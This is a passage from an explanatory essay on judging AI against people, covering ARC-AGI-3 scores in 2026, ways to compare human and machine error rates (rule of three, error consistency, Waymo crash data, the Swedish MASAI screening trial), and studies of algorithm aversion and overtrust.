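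Enthusiasts have loosened parts of the definition of human-level intelligence, and critics have added to it. *Turing cycles* (2026) suggests that asking whether a machine has human-level intelligence is a mistake, because the term covers many different abilities and the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another. It would help to ask about one ability at a time, as the designers of ARC-AGI-3 tried to do.

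### Nine months of ARC-AGI-3

In March, the ARC Prize Foundation released *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of simple games with no instructions. The player has to explore to work out the goal and the rules, and then win. The games need no language or outside knowledge, and people could solve all of them. The best models scored under 1%.

| 2026 | Model | Score on the standard set-up |
|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
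| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |

The contrast between 100% for people and under 1% for machines came partly from the scoring. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the 100% means people solved every game, while a model's score also depends on how many actions it took. The rule takes the number of actions used by the second-best of ten people, divides it by the number the model used, and squares the result. A model that takes twice as many actions as that person to finish a level gets 25%. By the same rule, a person who took one and a half times as many would get only 44%.

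The models' failure in March was still real. ARC Prize planned to stop a model once it had used five times as many actions as the person, and any level finished within that limit earns at least 4%. A total below 1% therefore suggests that the models finished hardly any levels, not just that they were slow.

In the spring, ARC Prize studied 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to see what went wrong. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, the models noticed details but couldn't combine them. In one game, Opus 4.7 found within six steps that one action turned a container and another poured paint, but it never realised that it had to line up the container before pouring. The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about key combinations for Breakout, in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball.

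By September these failures had largely disappeared in the best model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of rules and planned with them. On an adapted set-up it scored 99.9% and used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize admits that it had expected people to keep their lead in efficiency. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% on the adapted set-up in November. The model scored 70.3% on the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes.

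Critics and enthusiasts can each pick the score they prefer. OpenAI announced the "AGI era" based on the 99.9% score, while The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* emphasised the 62.7%. In the standard set-up, a model carries only its own notes from one step to the next. In the adapted one, it also keeps its earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. People remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the adapted set-up seems closer to the conditions people played under. The standard one is better for comparing models from different companies because it treats them all alike.

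Other kinds of help would make the comparison with people unfair. With software that researchers had written for one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game but 0% on one that was new to it. That software contained part of the researchers' solution, whereas the adapted set-up gives Astra no hints about the games.

ARC Prize is now planning new tests, and says that Astra's score doesn't prove that AGI has arrived. This isn't moving the goalposts, because ARC Prize said in March that a perfect score wouldn't be proof. Opus 5's results also give a good reason to want a new test. Anthropic developed the model after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that on a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3, and did worse than its predecessor when a game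 combined rules in an unfamiliar way.

But ARC Prize has met only half of Gilestro's demand. It said in advance what wouldn't count as proof, but not what would, which is much harder. Its method also guarantees low scores at first, because the designers look for tasks that people can do and current models can't. Someone could just as easily collect tasks for which the reverse is true. Each new test of this kind therefore shows that a gap still exists somewhere, but not how large it is overall.

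### How long do named failures last?

In the July newsletter *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto called the model's 7.8% both terrible and astonishing, and guessed that models would master the test by the end of the year if the trend continued. That was about right for the adapted set-up. Most forecasts of AI progress have been too low. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of them in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), and found that AI experts had been too cautious, the public and professional forecasters had done worse, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Even Todd, who was more bullish than most, expected models to reach only 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and they had reached 94% by September.

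Later results in mathematics also made part of the reply to Chen and colleagues out of date. Marcus and his co-authors played down the Erdős problems that LLMs had solved, saying that the models mostly searched and recombined existing techniques, and that some of the problems were unsolved only because they were obscure. This argument had some merit at the time. Gilestro cites a project in which a system based on Gemini tried 700 of Erdős's open conjectures and found apparently new solutions to five.

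In May, however, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a well-known 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. In October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about how hard it is for computers to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

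Those results refute both reasons for discounting the mathematics. Someone could still say that the new proofs only recombine older ideas at a deeper level, but would then have to explain why the same isn't true of human proofs. The rest of the reply still stands, because a model can prove a famous conjecture and be unreliable in ordinary work.

Some failures have lasted much longer than those on ARC-AGI-3. LLMs have made things up for as long as people have used them, and Chen and colleagues say only that it now happens less. In Epoch AI's recent trial on real office tasks, even the leading models fell short of what Epoch expects from an employee. Kodner and colleagues say that neural networks have failed since the 1980s to reproduce the mistakes children make with the English past tense.

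The failures that disappear quickly tend to be specific ones, partly because models are improving and partly because developers can work on a failure once somebody has described it. The complaint that AI "makes things up" lasts longer, partly because it is vague. It will remain true until models make nothing up, and it is true of people too. A critic could make this complaint testable by predicting, for example, that at the end of 2027 the best model will still invent more than one in 100 of the references it gives. If the model does better, the critic should say so before choosing a new number.

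## How should human and machine error rates be compared?

People can check whether a model invents more than one in 100 of its references and still disagree about what the result means. Suppose a hospital learns that a program gets 3% of scans wrong and that people get 5% wrong. If the hospital replaced its staff with the program, it could still end up with more mistakes than before, or with fewer mistakes that do more harm.

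### The same cases

A program may have a lower overall error rate than people because it was given easier scans. Suppose it gets 2% of easy scans and 12% of hard ones wrong, while people get 1% and 9% wrong. If nine-tenths of the program's scans are easy, its overall error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 12% = 3%. If half of the people's scans are hard, their rate is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 9% = 5%. The people's overall rate is higher even though they are more accurate on both kinds of scan.

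The choice of cases seems to matter in breast screening, where radiologists check mammograms (breast X-rays) for cancer. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes a review of sixteen studies. When radiologists read mammograms for an experiment, AI scored 0.87 and they scored 0.81. (The score is the chance of rating a random mammogram with cancer as more suspicious than a random one without.) But AI did only about as well as radiologists when it was compared with their original readings of mammograms from women screened consecutively. Experiments often include far more cancers than ordinary screening does, and the radiologists know that no patient depends on their answer. Either difference could explain why AI's lead disappeared.

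Giving both sides the same scans solves this problem, but it isn't always possible, because a reading can change what happens to the patient next. In those cases, researchers can assign patients at random. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a large German study, didn't do this, and its two groups of women differed in breast density, which affects how well a mammogram shows cancer. Researchers can adjust only for differences they have measured.

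### What counts as an error

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities and has to report any contact that causes damage, however slight. Most figures for human drivers come from police records. Waymo cites an official estimate that police never hear about 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of those that injure someone, so comparing the raw counts would make the taxis look worse relative to human drivers than they are.

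Even when both sides count the same crashes, a comparison can mislead if one rate is calculated per crash and the other per car. Waymo gives the example of two human drivers who each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless taxi that travels 100 miles and then hits someone else's car has also crashed once in 100 miles. Comparing the taxi with the 200-mile figure makes it look twice as dangerous as the human drivers, though its crash rate per car is the same as theirs.

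Being in a crash is also different from causing one. The Tucson news report *Data* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit them. A count of fatal crashes involving Waymo cars includes this one, but doesn't show whether the Waymo car did anything wrong. Counting every crash regardless of fault is reasonable if the same rule applies to human drivers.

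In breast screening, a miss is harder to define. Doctors count interval cancers, which are found after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due. They make up about 30% of cancers in screened women, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. The radiologist overlooked some of them, but others grew quickly after the mammogram or didn't show up on it, so even a perfect reader would have some interval cancers.

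### Better than which people?

One program described in *ESR Essentials* did better than 61% of 101 radiologists. Switching to it would improve accuracy at a clinic with a weak radiologist but reduce it at a clinic with one of the best.

Waymo compares its taxis with all drivers in the same areas, including drunk and distracted ones. This comparison suits a city that wants to know how the taxis affect road safety, provided they replace a typical mix of drivers. A sober, careful person deciding whether to drive home or take a Waymo needs a comparison with sober, careful drivers. Waymo says this is difficult because nobody records how many miles such people drive.

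The program might also replace a pair of people. In many screening programmes two radiologists read each mammogram, so a program that beats either of them might still be worse than both together. Where radiologists are scarce, the alternative to the program might be a long wait. (The human figure also depends on how researchers chose the people and how much time and practice they had.)

### How much evidence is enough?

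If the program got three of 100 scans wrong and people got five of 100 wrong, the program's true error rate could easily be anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5%, and the people's from 1.6% to 11.3%. These ranges are 95% confidence intervals, calculated by a method that captures the true value at least 95% of the time. If the same 3% and 5% came from 1,000 scans each, we could be fairly confident that people make more errors, but the difference might be as small as 0.3 percentage points or as large as 3.7.

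A record with no errors needs the same caution. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, addressed surgeons who reported a series of operations without a death or complication. They recommended a formula now known as the rule of three. If something hasn't happened in n trials, the 95% upper limit on its probability is about 3/n. A surgeon with 100 operations and no complications might therefore have a complication rate as high as 3%.

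To see where the 3 comes from, let p be the chance of failure on each trial. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. We want the value of p that makes this chance 5%, so we set (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

Eypasch and colleagues give the rule for use with more than 30 trials. For ten trials, the exact upper limit on the error rate is 26%, slightly below the rule's 30%. So even the models that answered the car wash question correctly ten times in a row might get it wrong a quarter of the time.

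By the rule of three, it takes a great deal of data to show that a disaster is rare. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. The rule of three gives 3 ÷ (1.09 per 100 million), or about 275 million miles, and their exact formula gives the same answer. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far. If one person died along the way, the cars would need about 435 million miles to meet the same standard.

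Showing that the cars are safer than people takes much longer. If their true death rate were 20% lower than the human rate, they would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it, which would take the same fleet about 500 years. By then the human rate would have changed. Kalra and Paddock note that it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars had improved.

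By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. That is close to 275 million, but the motorcyclist's death means those miles weren't free of fatal crashes, and Waymo says it still can't do a meaningful statistical test on fatal crashes alone. The calculation also assumes that nothing important changes while the miles accumulate, a condition that the safety researcher Lorenzo Strigini, quoted in Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), calls "invariance in a system and the way it is used". Waymo's total combines many versions of its software, so it is only indirect evidence about the version now on the road.

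No human driver could meet the standard of 275 million miles without a death either, since covering that distance at 15,000 miles a year would take more than 18,000 years. There is still good reason to ask for more evidence about the software. We know a lot about new drivers from the millions of similar people who have driven before them, whereas a new program may have a flaw that nobody has seen and that every car running it will share. But it would be unfair to accept no other evidence than 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving can't settle the matter, and recommend adding simulations and tests of particular situations.

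Treating 3/n as a best guess is also a mistake. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that people who use the rule to compare options may be mixing methods. For example, an experienced surgeon might have a complication rate of 2%, while a newcomer has had no complications in 50 operations. The newcomer's upper limit is 6%, but 50 operations are too few to tell whether the newcomer is worse.

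### Which errors do more harm?

If six women in 1,000 have breast cancer, a program that calls every mammogram clear is wrong only 0.6% of the time, although it misses every cancer. Medical researchers therefore report two figures. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test correctly identifies, which is zero for this program. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom a test correctly clears, which is 100% here.

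Some errors are worse than others, so it helps to calculate the expected harm. This is how often each kind of error happens multiplied by how much harm it does, added up over all kinds of error. If a serious error does 100 times as much harm as a minor one, it counts as much as 100 minor errors.

| Per 1,000 scans | Serious errors | Minor errors | All errors | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 10 | 20 | 30 | 10 × 100 + 20 = 1,020 |
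| People | 2 | 48 | 50 | 2 × 100 + 48 = 248 |

The program makes fewer errors, but if a serious error is 100 times as bad as a minor one, it does about four times as much harm. It would still do more harm at any ratio above three and a half.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable about 795,000 people a year in the United States, and that fifteen conditions account for more than half of this harm. A program that was slightly worse than doctors at recognising those fifteen conditions and better at recognising all others could have a lower error rate and still hurt more people.

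Improvements can be uneven too. In one trial that Sánchez describes, doctors found adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous, in 54.8% of patients when software helped them look and in 40.4% when it didn't. The gain was mostly in adenomas smaller than a centimetre. The trial didn't measure how many patients later got cancer, so we can't tell how much harm the extra detections prevented.

People may reasonably disagree about how to weigh different errors, so researchers should report each kind separately. They should also define the categories carefully. Waymo counts crashes with a "serious injury or worse", and explains that leaving out deaths could make a dangerous system look safe, because a car that killed people instead of injuring them would have fewer serious injuries on its record.

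### When two readers make the same mistake

A hospital can reduce its misses by having two people read every scan. If each person misses 5% of cases and their misses are independent, both will miss only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. If the hospital instead uses two copies of a program that misses 3%, and the copies always give the same answer, the pair will still miss 3%. The program is better than a person when each works alone, but two copies of it miss twelve times as many cases as two independent people.

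Human errors aren't independent either, since some cases are hard for everyone. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured how often people and image-recognition networks go wrong on the same pictures. If two observers are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, the share of pictures on which they are both right or both wrong should be

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

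Error consistency, written κ, compares this with what actually happened:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

If two readers are each right 95% of the time, chance alone would make them both right or both wrong on 90.5% of cases. If they agree in this way on 97%, κ is 0.065 ÷ 0.095, or about 0.68. A κ of 0 means their errors overlap no more than chance would produce, and a κ of 1 means they are wrong on exactly the same cases.

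In one experiment, the pictures combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. Error consistency between people averaged 0.33, but between people and a standard network it was 0.07. Between the standard network and another network modelled on the brain's visual system, it was 0.71. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the networks worked very differently from people but much like one another.

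We can use these values to calculate how often two readers both miss a case at a given κ. If one reader misses a share a of cases and the other misses a share b, the share that both miss is ab + κ(a + b − 2ab)/2.

| Pair of readers | κ | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Two people who miss 5% each, independent | 0 | 0.25% |
| Two people who miss 5% each | 0.33 | 1.8% |
| Two copies of a program that misses 3% | 1 | 3% |
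| Two different programs that miss 3% each | 0.71 | 2.2% |
| A person who misses 5% and a program that misses 3% | 0.07 | 0.4% |

The person and the program make the best realistic pair. Even if the program missed 10%, twice as many as the person, they would both miss only about 1%, compared with 1.8% for two people. A program that misses more than a person does can therefore still be a better second reader, because its misses overlap less with the first reader's. But these values of κ come from older networks and unusual pictures, and on silhouettes the networks' errors were more like people's. A hospital would have to measure κ on its own scans and count false alarms, which usually increase when either reader can raise one.

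*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two LLMs choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Across pairs of 71 models answering 14,042 questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On another set of questions, usually with ten options each, the average for 349 models was 42%, compared with 13% for random picking. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs, so a second opinion from a rival company's model may not help much.

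This doesn't show that LLMs share mistakes more than people do, because Kim and colleagues didn't measure how often people choose the same wrong answer. Some wrong options are tempting to everyone. If the official answer to a question is wrong, good models that all give the correct answer will also seem to share a mistake.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used an LLM picked at random from those in the study, about 20% got none. Presumably some of those applicants were unsuited to the job, and the models correctly ranked them low. But an applicant whom one model underrates is likely to be underrated at the next firm too, and a single model's error rate does not measure this repetition.

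### Will anyone notice the mistake?

An error that somebody catches in time usually does less harm. If the hospital's staff catch 20% of the program's errors but 60% of one another's, then 24 of the program's 30 errors per 1,000 scans go uncorrected, compared with 20 of the staff's 50. The program has the lower error rate, but it leaves patients with more uncorrected errors.

A bizarre mistake can be safer than a sensible-looking one because people are more likely to notice it. Someone whose AI system tells them to walk to the car wash will probably realize that they need to bring the car, but they might never question a plausible but wrong figure in a table. People who judge errors by how stupid they look may therefore treat the less dangerous ones as more serious.

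Some machine errors are almost impossible to notice one case at a time. Sánchez describes a program that hospitals were using to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Outside researchers found that, given one patient who developed sepsis and one who didn't, the program rated the first as riskier only 63% of the time. Doctors see individual warnings rather than the overall pattern, so it took a study of many patients to show how weak the program was.

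Researchers increasingly use one LLM to mark another's answers. Shared errors make this a poor check, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the model will mark the answer correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. The program's 3% error rate may therefore be too low if another model marked its answers.

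People can also fail to catch a program's mistakes because they trust it. In an experiment that Sánchez reviews, radiologists read mammograms much less accurately when the AI's suggestion was wrong. In another, wrong advice from an AI model misled doctors who had taken a course on how such models work. We therefore can't predict how often a doctor using a program will err from the error rate of either one alone.

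In a randomised trial of written medical cases, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 by itself scored 92%. The doctors evidently got little benefit from a tool that did much better than they did. This doesn't show that hospitals should remove their doctors, because in these cases someone had already examined the patients and written down the relevant facts. GPT-4 is also an old model now, and we don't know how doctors would do with a current one.

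Using AI may change the human error rate. In one study, doctors' adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using AI routinely. The study only compared results before and after, so something else might have caused the drop. But if the doctors did lose skill, a human baseline measured before they adopted AI would overstate how well staff would perform if the software failed and they had to take over.

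### AI in Swedish breast screening

The Swedish Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial avoided many of these problems by comparing two ways of running a whole screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in Sweden.

In the other group, software first gave each mammogram a risk score. Only mammograms with a high score went to two radiologists, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% went to just one. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University.

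Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. The table combines these results with the detection rates that Sánchez reports and the group sizes from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
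| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Random assignment should have given the two groups similar cases, and the researchers counted cancers and false alarms the same way in both. The trial's baseline was also the practice that the software would replace in Sweden. A programme that has only one radiologist read each mammogram would need a different trial.

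Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers, with an uncertainty range of 9% to 51%. An earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference not quite large enough to rule out chance. In that analysis, 1.5% of women in each group had a false alarm, and specificity was the same in both groups at the end, so the extra cancers didn't come from sending everyone for more tests. Radiologists using AI also had 44% less reading to do.

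The trial mainly tested whether using AI would increase the rate of interval cancers. The researchers had decided in advance that AI would pass if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI therefore passed narrowly, but the trial doesn't show that it lowers the rate.

The better sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of that number and the interval cancers. The rates work out to about 75 more cancers found at screening in the AI group, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Even if interval cancers had not fallen, sensitivity would have risen to about 78% because radiologists found more cancers at screening.

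Most of the other extra cancers might have shown up at the next screening or later, in which case AI helped doctors find them early. Or they might never have caused trouble, which doctors call overdiagnosis, and the women had unnecessary treatment. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a paper by an expert panel, considers early detection more likely because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and hadn't reached the lymph nodes. Those features are encouraging, but they can't show how many of the cancers would have become dangerous.

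The trial gives some information about severity. The AI group had 75 invasive interval cancers and the control group had 89. For tumours of stage T2 or higher, which are usually larger than two centimetres, the counts were 38 and 48. These numbers are small, and Gommers and colleagues report them only descriptively. As Sánchez points out, the trial measured neither deaths from breast cancer nor overdiagnosis, so nobody can yet calculate the full difference in harm.

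A great advantage of testing the whole arrangement, instead of predicting its results from separate error rates, is that the researchers didn't need to know how often the software and the radiologists make the same mistakes, or how often a radiologist notices that the software is wrong. If a radiologist overlooked a cancer because the software hadn't marked it, the cancer counted against the AI group if it later came to light as an interval cancer.

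But at least one radiologist read every mammogram in both groups, so the trial doesn't show whether the software would be safe alone or whether it reads mammograms better than a radiologist. It also doesn't show how the software would do as an extra reader. Another study, ScreenTrustCAD, tested that by having AI read mammograms independently alongside two radiologists who didn't see its results. The three readers did better than the usual two, but the radiologists still had to read every mammogram.

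## Do people judge machine errors more harshly than human ones?

A hospital could know exactly how often its staff and its software make mistakes and still make the worse choice between them, if the staff forgave one another's mistakes but gave up on the software after its first. Psychologists and economists have found some people who behave like this, others who trust machines too much, and others who blame a machine less than the person working with it. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the participants were making different kinds of judgement.

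### Betting on the worse forecaster

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) imagine a driver who leaves the usual route to avoid traffic and gets to work 20 minutes late. Most drivers would shrug this off, but if a GPS device had made the same mistake, many would be reluctant to use it again. The researchers call a preference for a human forecaster over a more accurate formula "algorithm aversion".

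In their first study, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school. They saw eight facts about each applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted the applicant's later percentile rank among classmates. A statistical model also predicted each rank from the same facts. One group began by forecasting the ranks of 15 applicants and learning the true results, a second saw the model's forecasts and the true results, a third saw both sets of forecasts, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their bonus for ten more applicants would depend on their own forecasts or the model's.

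The model's forecasts missed by 22 percentiles on average and the participants' by 27, so choosing the model would have earned participants about 40 cents more. But people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even if they had seen it outperform them. Seeing their own mistakes didn't make people significantly less likely to choose their own forecasts.

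Dietvorst and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 410 people and then 1,036, this time asking them to rank US states by number of airline passengers. People's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. The effect was weaker than in the first study. On a scale where 0 means no connection between seeing both forecasters and rejecting the model, and 1 means a perfect connection, the effect calculated from the published statistics was 0.38 in the first study and 0.12 and 0.15 in the airline studies. Among people who had seen the model do better, the effect could have been chance in the smaller airline study but was too strong to be chance in the larger one.

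In all these studies people chose between the model and themselves, so the results could reflect pride as much as distrust of machines. Another study avoided this by having 354 people choose between the model and an earlier participant. The effect remained, at 0.23. Seeing the model's forecasts lowered people's confidence in it by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. Seeing the earlier participant's forecasts lowered confidence in that participant by about 0.2 points, although the participant's mistakes were larger.

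This is good evidence of harsher treatment, but some of the lost confidence was reasonable. People started out more confident in the model than in the stranger, and may have expected it to be nearly perfect. Anyone who learns that a model misses by more than 20 percentiles should expect less of it. Their mistake was ending up about equally confident in both when the model was still better. Across the studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human.

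A follow-up paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. This suggests that people who reject algorithms object partly to giving up control, not only to the errors.

### If one algorithm fails, will the next?

People may also hold one machine's failure against a different machine. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, tested this in 13 studies with 3,724 participants. One study used a news story about Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy whose home care was cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half the readers were told, correctly, that an algorithm had made the decision, and half were told that a person had. They then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky was to get it wrong.

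On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person, a difference of 0.36 standard deviations. If we picked one reader of each version at random, the one who read about the algorithm would give the higher rating about 60% of the time. Longoni and colleagues found nearly the same difference in a nationally representative sample of Americans and among people who worked or had trained in technology.

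Readers might have thought that algorithms were worse at calculating benefits, regardless of what had happened in Arkansas. To test this, Longoni and colleagues told all 502 participants in another study that 35% to 40% of such calculations were wrong. The gap between algorithms and people was 0.55 standard deviations, larger than before. Participants also thought that different states' algorithms were much more alike than their officials were, and this belief statistically accounted for most of the gap. How much participants knew about AI made no difference.

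Longoni and colleagues attribute this to the familiar habit of seeing members of other groups as alike. To test that explanation, they told some participants that the algorithms, or the people, doing this work differed greatly from one another. The gap between algorithms and people then disappeared. This information shouldn't have mattered if participants had simply been holding algorithms to a higher standard.

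A flaw in one algorithm is evidence of a flaw in another only to the extent that the two are likely to be alike. Suppose one system in five is badly flawed, and Arkansas turns out to have a flawed one. If there is a 50% chance that Kentucky uses a copy of it, the chance that Kentucky's system is flawed rises from 20% to 60%. If the chance of a copy is 5%, it rises only to 24%. Longoni and colleagues point out that government agencies build their own systems or buy them from various companies, so participants probably generalised too much. The same inference would be much safer for two chatbots built on one LLM, and it is also fairly safe for two officials who learned the job from the same faulty manual.

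### Failing a question that people find easy

Mistakes on easy questions are especially embarrassing. When people judge other people, this makes sense, because failing an easy question is stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one. The table gives invented chances that an able and a less able candidate will fail a question. The last column divides the less able candidate's chance by the able candidate's, to show how strongly a failure suggests that the candidate is less able.

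| | Able one fails | Less able one fails | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, easy question | 2% | 30% | 15 |
| Person, hard question | 50% | 90% | 1.8 |
| Machine, easy or hard question | 15% | 30% | 2 |

Failing an easy question is strong evidence that a person lacks ability, because able people almost never fail one. The machine in the table is no less likely to fail easy questions than hard ones, so failing an easy one is no stronger evidence against its ability than any other failure.

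*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) tested the 2023 version of ChatGPT on 414 school mathematics problems. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for people. How hard people found a problem barely predicted whether ChatGPT would solve it. But when 911 people predicted its results, they gave it about a 90% chance on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest.

Participants then estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving one more problem, learned that it had passed or failed a different one, and estimated again. After a failure, their estimates fell further if the problem it had failed was easy for people. A separate group did the same for a human test-taker. The extra drop after failing an easy problem was about twice as large for the human as for ChatGPT, although a difference of that size could be due to chance.

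People in this experiment were therefore no harsher on the machine than on the person. If anything, they treated the two too much alike. They applied a rule to ChatGPT that works for people, but ChatGPT's failures didn't follow the human pattern.

Dreyfuss and Raux also studied Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. They showed 905 current or expecting parents some of its useless answers. Some parents saw understandable misreadings, and the rest saw bizarre answers. If someone asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to fit the seat is easier to understand than advice on baby food. Other parents had rated both kinds equally useless. The bizarre answers reduced trust 75% more than the understandable ones, and only 39% of the parents who saw them chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Afterwards, 1.3% of the parents who saw bizarre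 answers and 3.3% of the others used Dewey, but that is only about six people against fifteen.

Most of Dewey's answers were useful, so the parents who saw bizarre mistakes were probably too pessimistic, but they had no way of knowing how good the other answers were. The experiment had no human adviser, so we can't tell whether parents would have forgiven a person for the same answers.

A more recent experiment casts some doubt on whether mistakes on easy tasks matter much to users. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if it succeeded.

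Average bids were 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. But people who rarely read or watched anything about AI bid less after seeing five easy errors than after seeing five hard ones. Easy errors also lowered participants' general opinion of how useful AI is slightly more than hard errors did. So the earlier finding may hold for what people believe about AI, but matter less when they decide whether to use a particular tool.

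The number of errors did affect bids, which averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. If the tool had kept succeeding at the rate participants had seen, using it would have been worth 45 cents after one error and 25 after five, a drop of 20 cents, but bids fell by only six. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they had some reason not to expect the same success rate. Even so, they don't seem to have overreacted to its errors.

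In Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan's *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), each participant estimated an LLM's chance of answering a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on 79 kinds of task and trained a program to predict them. The program predicted that people had a 46% chance of changing their estimate after seeing a wrong answer and a 32% chance after seeing a right one.

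We can't conclude that people are biased against LLMs, because the researchers didn't ask about human answers. People who expect a right answer also learn more from a wrong one, whoever gives it.

Treating failure at an easy task as damning is reasonable if the machine's abilities are connected in the way a person's are, or if the easy task is part of the harder one. A machine that often gets 7 × 8 wrong can't be trusted with long multiplication, however it works. If the job itself consists of easy tasks, failing them matters regardless of what else the machine can do. But it is a mistake to use such a failure to dismiss an ability that doesn't depend on the easy task and that the machine has shown in other ways.

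### People who trust machines too much

The same habit of generalising can make people too generous to machines. Someone who sees a machine solve a hard problem may assume it can solve all the easier ones. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people overestimate AI systems compared with themselves, and that they expect a system's different abilities to go together even after seeing evidence that they don't.

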